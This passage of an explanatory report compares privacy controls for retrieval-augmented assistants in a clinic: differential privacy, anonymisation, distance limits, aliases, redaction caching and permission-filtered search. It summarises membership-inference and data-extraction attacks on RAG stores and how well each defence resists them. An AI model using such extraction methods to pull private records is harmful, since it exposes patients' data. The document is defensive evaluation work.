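Each question uses up more of the budget. If one answer can multiply the odds by e^ε, two can multiply them by e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). After T answers, the total is Tε, so 100 answers at ε = 10 add up to 1,000, which gives no protection.

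### How Private-RAG rations documents

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, slow this growth by giving each document its own budget. Most questions concern only a few documents, so there is no need to charge the rest. If each answer costs ε_q and a document may contribute to at most M answers, then for any number of questions:

total ε ≤ M × ε_q

Whenever a document's relevance to a question exceeds a threshold, the system deducts ε_q from that document's budget. Once the budget runs out, the system never retrieves the document again.

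To write an answer, the system divides the retrieved documents into groups and has them vote on each token:

1. The model predicts the next token separately from each group, and once more without any documents.
2. A program counts how many groups agree with the prediction made without documents, and adds random noise to the count.
3. If enough groups agree, the system uses that prediction.
4. Otherwise it draws a token at random, giving a token with u votes a weight of e^(ηu/2), where η is the part of the budget set aside for the draw.

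Only a draw and the tests leading up to it use the privacy budget, so words the model would have written anyway use little of it. Each document can change only one group's vote, which limits its influence.

This also limits what the system can usefully answer. Suppose the clerk asks what Anna Reyes owes, and only one group out of 30 contains her bill and votes for £140, while the other 29 agree on another answer. With η = 1, £140 gets a weight of about 1.6 and the other answer gets about 2 million. The clerk has almost no chance of getting the right amount, because the system is meant to hide facts that come from a single document.

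Wu and colleagues tested the design on questions that draw on many documents. They used 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections, 400 linked questions from a third, and 100 from ChatDoctor, a collection of patient-doctor conversations. With a total ε of 10, their methods usually gave better answers than the same model without any documents. Counting every question against every document required a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well. The three models tested date from 2022 and 2023, so their answer quality is weak evidence about current systems, but the guarantee does not depend on the model.

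They also tried an attack that asks 30 questions to find out whether a particular conversation is in the store. Its score is the chance that it ranks a stored conversation above one from outside the store, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack scored about 0.6 without protection and 0.5 with it.

In the main tests, the system retired each document after one use (M = 1). This matters less when each question needs different documents, but a clinic's staff ask about the same patients repeatedly. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, calculates how quickly documents would be retired if questions arrived at random. The chance that a document is still available falls to half after about 70 questions if it is relevant to 1% of them, and after fewer than three if it is relevant to 25%. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as documents, which uses no extra privacy budget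 because those answers are already private.

A second version of the system sets a separate relevance threshold for each question, so that it draws on the privacy budgets of fewer unnecessary documents. On the linked questions, this raised the share of retrieved documents that were among the 50 most relevant from 18% to 41%. Most were still outside the top 50 because many of the best documents were no longer available.

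### What the guarantee leaves out

A total ε of 10 is a weak guarantee. It allows an output to be about 22,000 times as likely with a document as without it, so it does not rule out an attack that succeeds almost every time. Zhang, who also co-wrote *Private-RAG*, found no justification for ε = 10 based on real deployments and concludes that the value reflects where the methods become useful. The failed attack is encouraging, but it is evidence about only one attack on one collection.

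The clinic wants to protect patients, but research in this area often protects one document at a time, as *ScoreShield* (2026) confirms. If the limit for each document is ε, the general limit for a patient with m documents is mε. In Zhang's example, a limit of 10 per document becomes 200 for a patient with 20 records. The actual leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

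A fact that appears in many documents may get no practical protection. Suppose 25 of the 30 groups contain a note that mentions Anna Reyes's 15 mg dose. Those groups would outvote the other five, and removing any one note would hardly change the result. The system could tell the clerk the dose while staying within the limit for each document. Merging all of a patient's notes into one document would fix this, but the retriever would then have to treat years of treatment as a single item.

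Showing sources also breaks the guarantee, because displaying Anna Reyes's note proves that it is in the store. Many organisations want their assistants to cite documents so that staff can check the answers. To keep the guarantee, they would have to give up citations or find a way to make them private.

Other designs use the privacy budget differently. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that privately extracts keywords from the retrieved documents and answers from those alone. According to Zhang, it starts to give better answers than a model without documents at an ε of about 2, but that ε covers only one answer, and each new question adds to the total. DP-SynRAG uses its whole budget in advance to create artificial documents, and the assistant never consults the originals again. Users can then ask as many questions as they like without further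 privacy loss. However, the artificial documents preserve general patterns rather than individual records, so they would be unlikely to include Anna Reyes's bill.

Differential privacy would suit the clinic better for a question that many notes answer in the same way and no single note affects much, such as which side effects patients on methotrexate usually report. The billing clerk needs one fact from one patient's record, so the clinic still has to decide which facts to release and consider what those facts, including the number of tablets on a bill, reveal together.

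## What the controls cost in answers, time and labour

If the clerk asks what dose Anna Reyes takes, any control that works will withhold the answer. That loss is unavoidable because the dose is the secret. If the clerk asks what Reyes owes and the redactor has masked every number in her notes, the clerk also gets no answer, although billing staff are allowed to see amounts. This is collateral loss, the removal of safe facts along with the secret.

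Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the March visit. Without any rule, a complete answer would contain five facts: the date, the doctor, the amount, the fact that it is unpaid, and the dose. Let F be the facts in the complete answer, P the facts the clerk may know and G the facts the clerk gets. F \ P means the facts in F that are not in P. Then:

unavoidable loss = |F \ P| / |F|

collateral loss = |(F ∩ P) \ G| / |F|

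| Control | What the clerk gets | Unavoidable loss | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactor that hides only the dose | Date, doctor, amount, unpaid | 1/5 | 0 |
| Redactor that masks every number | Doctor, unpaid | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Gate that denies the appointment note | Date, amount, unpaid | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Gate, if the clinic keeps each visit on one page | Nothing | 1/5 | 4/5 |

The unavoidable loss is the same in every row because it depends on the rule, not on the control. In the earlier example of a reminder to a patient in hospital until May, the rule might forbid mentioning the stay but allow the assistant to take it into account. A redactor that removes the stay then causes collateral loss. If the rule also forbids answers based on a patient's health, the loss is unavoidable.

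SD-RAG's completeness score compares answers with reference answers that leave out the secrets. In this example, the reference would contain four facts. A redactor that hid only the dose could match all four, while one that masked every number would match two. Leaving out the dose never lowers the score, so the score measures only the loss of permitted facts. It also can't be used to tell whether a rule is too strict. If the clinic stopped clerks from seeing amounts, the reference answer would omit the amount too, and the assistant could get a perfect score while being useless for billing.

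Scoring against the complete answer has the opposite problem, because a redactor that leaked the dose would score five out of five, while a perfect redactor would score only four.

### Removing details before indexing

Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, tested what happens to search and answers when a program anonymises documents before indexing them. They used two collections, one of conversations between patients and doctors and one of emails from the energy company Enron. Their method, TRIP-RAG, gives each name, age or other detail e a priority:

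priority(e) = S_priv(e) − 0.5 S_retr(e) − 0.4 S_knw(e)

S_priv is how much a trained model's estimate of the document's privacy risk falls when the program hides e. S_retr is higher when e's vector is closer to the document's vector, and S_knw is higher when hiding e changes the document's vector more. The program replaces e with a general description if e's priority exceeds a threshold.

In one consultation, a 32-year-old man asked whether three named products would help him and his wife have a baby, and the doctor recommended folic acid for her. Replacing every detail turned the three products and the folic acid into "a medication", which made the advice useless to anyone who retrieved it. TRIP-RAG hid the man's age and sex but kept the names of the products.

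Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on search with Recall@k, which here means the overlap between the results from the original and anonymised stores. If R is the set of k documents that the original store returns for a question and R′ the set from the anonymised store:

Recall@k = |R ∩ R′| / k

The paper's abstract gives the loss with TRIP-RAG as less than 35%. That is true of most of the tests, but in one, Recall@1 fell to 0.611, a loss of 39%. Replacing every detail caused losses of 22% to 64%. The original store scores 1 by definition, so these figures show how much the results changed, not how much worse they became, since a different document might have answered the question equally well.

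Answers did get less similar to the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues scored them with BLEU, which counts short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. If that sequence has L words, the answer has a and the reference has r, a common form of ROUGE-L is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + r)

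With TRIP-RAG, both scores fell by between 30% and 47%. Some of the correct answers presumably contained private details, so part of the fall was unavoidable and the rest was collateral loss. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer is right. If the reference is "Anna Reyes owes £140", the correct answer "The balance is £140" scores 0.25 and the wrong answer "Anna Reyes owes £410" scores 0.75.

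In return, an attack that tried to extract private details recovered fewer of them. The leakage rate fell from 0.23 to 0.17 on the medical conversations and from 0.63 to 0.33 on the emails, which is still high. The true rates may be higher, because Zhu and colleagues counted only details that their detection program recognised, and they found that it missed some. They also gave no leakage rate for the version that replaced every detail, so their results don't show how much privacy was lost by using TRIP-RAG to keep more documents findable.

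TRIP-RAG would suit the clinic poorly because it produces one version of each document for everyone, but the doctor needs the dose and the clerk must not see it. The clinic would need a separate store for each role.

### Limiting or summarising what the retriever returns

A simpler control is to retrieve only documents whose vectors are close enough to the question's. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several distance limits on a collection of medical conversations. One attacker asked about particular diseases, and another used random web text to get the assistant to release whatever it could. The table gives the number of passages each attacker extracted.

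| Greatest distance allowed | ROUGE-L of ordinary answers | Extracted by asking about diseases | Extracted with random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.39 | 122 | 121 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 127 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 112 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 73 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 0.6 almost stopped the random attack with little downside, because random text is rarely close to a medical record. It did little against the attacker who knew what to ask for. The clinic's clerk also knows what to ask for, and a question about Anna Reyes's dose is bound to be close to her appointment note.

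Zeng and colleagues tested a defence in which a model picked out the relevant parts of each retrieved document before the answering model read them. The assistant's ROUGE-L score fell from 0.39 to 0.13. It scored 0.10 with no documents at all, so the defence removed about nine-tenths of the measured benefit of retrieval. The defence also roughly halved the number of passages extracted with random questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in ROUGE-L to distance limits, but the original results attribute it to this defence. Zeng and colleagues used a small model from 2023, and a current one would probably keep more of what an answer needs.

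### Aliases that a program reverses

Masking leaves the answering model with less information. An alias replaces a sensitive detail with a plausible substitute, so that the model can still see that two notes concern the same person. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs*, used aliases in a system called SEAG. It lets an organisation use a powerful model run by an outside company without showing that company its data:

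1. A small model on the organisation's own computers reads the question and the retrieved documents, and writes a table of sensitive details with an alias for each.
2. A program replaces each detail with its alias.
3. The outside model answers.
4. The program uses the table to restore the original details in the answer.

In the clinic, "Anna Reyes" might become "Clara Boyd" and £140 might become £155. The outside model would write that Clara Boyd owes £155, and the clerk would read that Anna Reyes owes £140. But calculations could go wrong. If the clerk asked for the total of three bills, the outside model would add three false amounts, and the table would have no entry for the sum.

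Almohaimeed and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to write example tables for 640 documents, then trained three small models on those tables. They tested the system with 600 questions about 300 other documents. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered more than 99% of the questions correctly from the original text. With aliases, the system both hid the answer from the outside model and gave the user the correct answer in 80–84% of cases.

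The score also counts a correct answer as a failure if the outside model received the real detail, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of users would get a wrong answer. The detail needed for the answer stayed hidden in 85–90% of cases, so the system hid it and failed to give the right answer in only about 5–6%. If the outside model was nearly always right when it received the real details, as it was with the original text, users got a correct answer about 95% of the time.

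The privacy results are less encouraging, with the small models correctly replacing only 75–78% of sensitive details. Each document contained about 15, so three or four per document would typically have stayed visible or received a faulty alias. The documents were only about 300 words long, and Almohaimeed and colleagues warn that longer ones may be harder.

Numbered placeholders, such as a tag that stands for "person 1", are less natural but easier to recognise and restore. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five existing detection and masking tools on artificial contracts, staff records, medical summaries and other documents. Even the best tool for UK English left at least one complete private value visible in 58% of documents. Masking every value is hard in long documents. The UK documents contained about 26 private values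 each, so a tool with an independent 99% chance of catching each one would still miss at least one in 23% of documents (1 − 0.99²⁶).

Beskorovainyi's tool left a complete value visible in only 0.2% of UK documents, and a program correctly restored at least 99% of the placeholders in the models' answers. In Russian, it correctly restored only 94.6% of the placeholders for names, mainly because it got the endings of surnames wrong. He developed the tool on documents from the same generator as the test documents and did not test it on real ones, so it will probably do worse in practice.

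Neither system would keep the dose from the clerk, because the program restores it before the clerk reads the answer. The clinic could change the last step to restore only the types of detail the requester's role allows, leaving a placeholder for the dose. It could then use a fixed rule to control who sees what, but would still rely on a model or detection tool to find every dose and label it correctly.

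### Extra model calls and stored copies

SEAG adds a call to a small model for every question, and SD-RAG adds at least one redaction call. Almohaimeed and colleagues do not report response times, but their small model writes out a table, so users would probably wait longer when the documents contain more sensitive details. The extra hardware is modest. They trained each small model on a single T4 graphics processor, whereas running a very large model in-house would take several processors costing about $25,000 or more each.

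A clinic can avoid repeated redaction by storing the results. Suppose it has 10,000 notes and three roles, and staff ask 200 questions a day. Redacting every note in advance for each role takes 30,000 model calls. Redacting on request, at one call per question, takes 150 days to reach that number. If the clinic then changes a rule for one role, redoing that role's stored notes takes another 10,000 calls, but redacting on request adds no calls.

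Another option is to redact a note the first time someone in a given role needs it, and reuse the copy after that. The program would store each copy with the role, the version of the note and the version of the rules, and discard it if the note or the rules changed. If it failed to discard old copies after the clinic introduced a rule against showing diagnoses, clerks would still see patients' diagnoses. Reuse is harder when a model redacts several notes together, as in SD-RAG, because the same combination of notes may not come up again.

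The clinic also has to choose whether to search the originals or the redacted copies. If it searches the originals and passes on redacted copies, it avoids the loss of recall that Zhu and colleagues measured. But a name in the question will still lead to that person's record, as in the John Doe example.

### Searching only permitted documents

A permission filter needs no extra model call, but it can slow the search or cause it to miss documents. *VADER* (2026) defines the recall of a filtered search as the share of the true nearest permitted items that the search finds. This measure differs from the overlap that Zhu and colleagues used.

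Comparing a question with every vector in a large store takes too long, so most systems use an approximate index. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to similar ones. The search program follows the links towards the question's vector and keeps a list of the best candidates it has seen. If it applies permissions afterwards, it needs a longer list to end up with enough permitted results. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the cost as:

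cost = a log n + bλs + c

Here n is the number of vectors in the index, s is the length of the candidate list without a filter, and a, b and c are constants measured on the system. λ is n divided by the number of vectors the requester may read, rounded up. If the clerk may read 5,000 of 100,000 chunks, λ is 20, and a list of 100 candidates has to grow to 2,000.

Giving each role its own index avoids this, because the role is allowed to read everything in its index, but the system has to store a shared document once for each role that can read it. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise in *HoneyBee*, which groups documents into overlapping partitions and copies a document only where the gain in speed justifies the storage. They tested it on a million Wikipedia paragraphs with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles, and compared it with a shared index whose results the database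 filtered after the search.

With roles arranged like an organisation chart, HoneyBee was up to six times as fast as the shared index at a recall of 0.95 and used 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage. Real organisations are probably closer to the first case, since departments tend to share whole sets of documents. Separate indexes for each role needed 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index, and those for each combination of roles needed up to 408 times.

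Han and colleagues report that their newer method, VEDA, was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. They ran the comparison themselves, with one role per search, so other workloads may show a smaller gain. They also found that a shared index with a filter is more efficient when the requester is allowed to read a large part of the store.

For a small clinic, these differences hardly matter, because the answering model will usually take much longer than the search. They matter more to a company with millions of documents and many simultaneous users. But recall matters to organisations of any size. At a recall of 0.95, the search misses on average one in twenty of the passages it should return. If Anna Reyes's bill is among those missed, the clerk suffers a collateral loss even though every permission is correct. Han and colleagues point out that a missed medical record could change a decision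 about treatment.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

A redaction rule such as "hide specific doses of medicine" takes a minute to write but much longer to check, because a small change of wording can affect what the model removes from any document. If the model gets 1% of notes wrong, the clinic would have to check about 300 randomly chosen notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the rule or the model.

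A gate is easier to check but takes more work to set up. Labelling 10,000 notes at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. If the clinic's billing system labelled every invoice automatically, a person would only have to label letters and other mixed documents. Language models can also draft labels, but a person would have to correct the kind of errors that Thornton and colleagues found.

Labels that name roles rather than individual users take less work to maintain. Zhong and colleagues note that large organisations may have tens of thousands of users but only tens or hundreds of roles, and that roles change less often than the people in them. A rule based on relationships, such as which doctor treats which patient, takes more upkeep because someone has to record each change unless the appointment system does so automatically.

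Splitting an index into partitions can speed up search but add to this work. With one shared index and a filter, withdrawing a role's access to a document means changing one permission. If the system has copied the document into several partitions, it has to update every partition that serves the role. A partition that contains only permitted documents may have no filter, so an outdated copy there could reach someone who has lost access.

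Automatic anonymisation also takes human work. Zhu and colleagues used 200 labelled examples to train their risk model. They set a different threshold for each collection, 0.0526 for the medical conversations and 0.2675 for the emails, so a clinic could not simply copy either number. Beskorovainyi tested and corrected his tool in six rounds before its final test. One problem he fixed was that a program failed to restore placeholders when the answering model had dropped a bracket.

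### Comparing the costs

Liu and colleagues warn that there is "no universal exchange rate between privacy and accuracy". A fall of 0.1 represents a different loss in ROUGE-L, Recall@k and SD-RAG's completeness score, so averaging the three would give a meaningless number. The table instead compares the kinds of effect the controls have on answers, time and labour.

| Design | Safe information it may remove | Extra work for each question | Upkeep |
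|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the answering model's prompt | Facts in answers that the model wrongly refuses to give | None | Editing and retesting the rule |
| Redaction on request | Facts that resemble the secret or appear beside it | At least one model call | Editing and retesting the rules |
| Redacted copies made in advance | The same, until someone corrects the copy | Choosing the right copy | Redacting again when notes or rules change |
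| Anonymised document store | Details in the text, and documents the search no longer finds | None | Anonymising and indexing again, and setting thresholds |
| Gate with filtered search | The rest of a refused document, and passages the search misses | A permission check and sometimes a slower search | Labels, roles and assignments |
| Aliases | Calculated results and details the program restores wrongly | One call to a small model or detection tool | Retraining or correcting the detector |
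| Sanitiser | Genuine instructions, or sentences that look suspicious | A scan of the retrieved text | Retesting against new attacks |
| Privacy budget for each document | Facts found in only one document, and documents with no budget left | Several predictions for each token | Tracking and setting budgets |

The clinic's IT staff pay for the controls' storage and model calls, whoever labels the documents spends hours doing it, and collateral loss mainly affects the clerks. If a clerk has to ask a doctor to look up an amount that the redactor masked by mistake, that also takes the doctor's time, which none of these tests measured.
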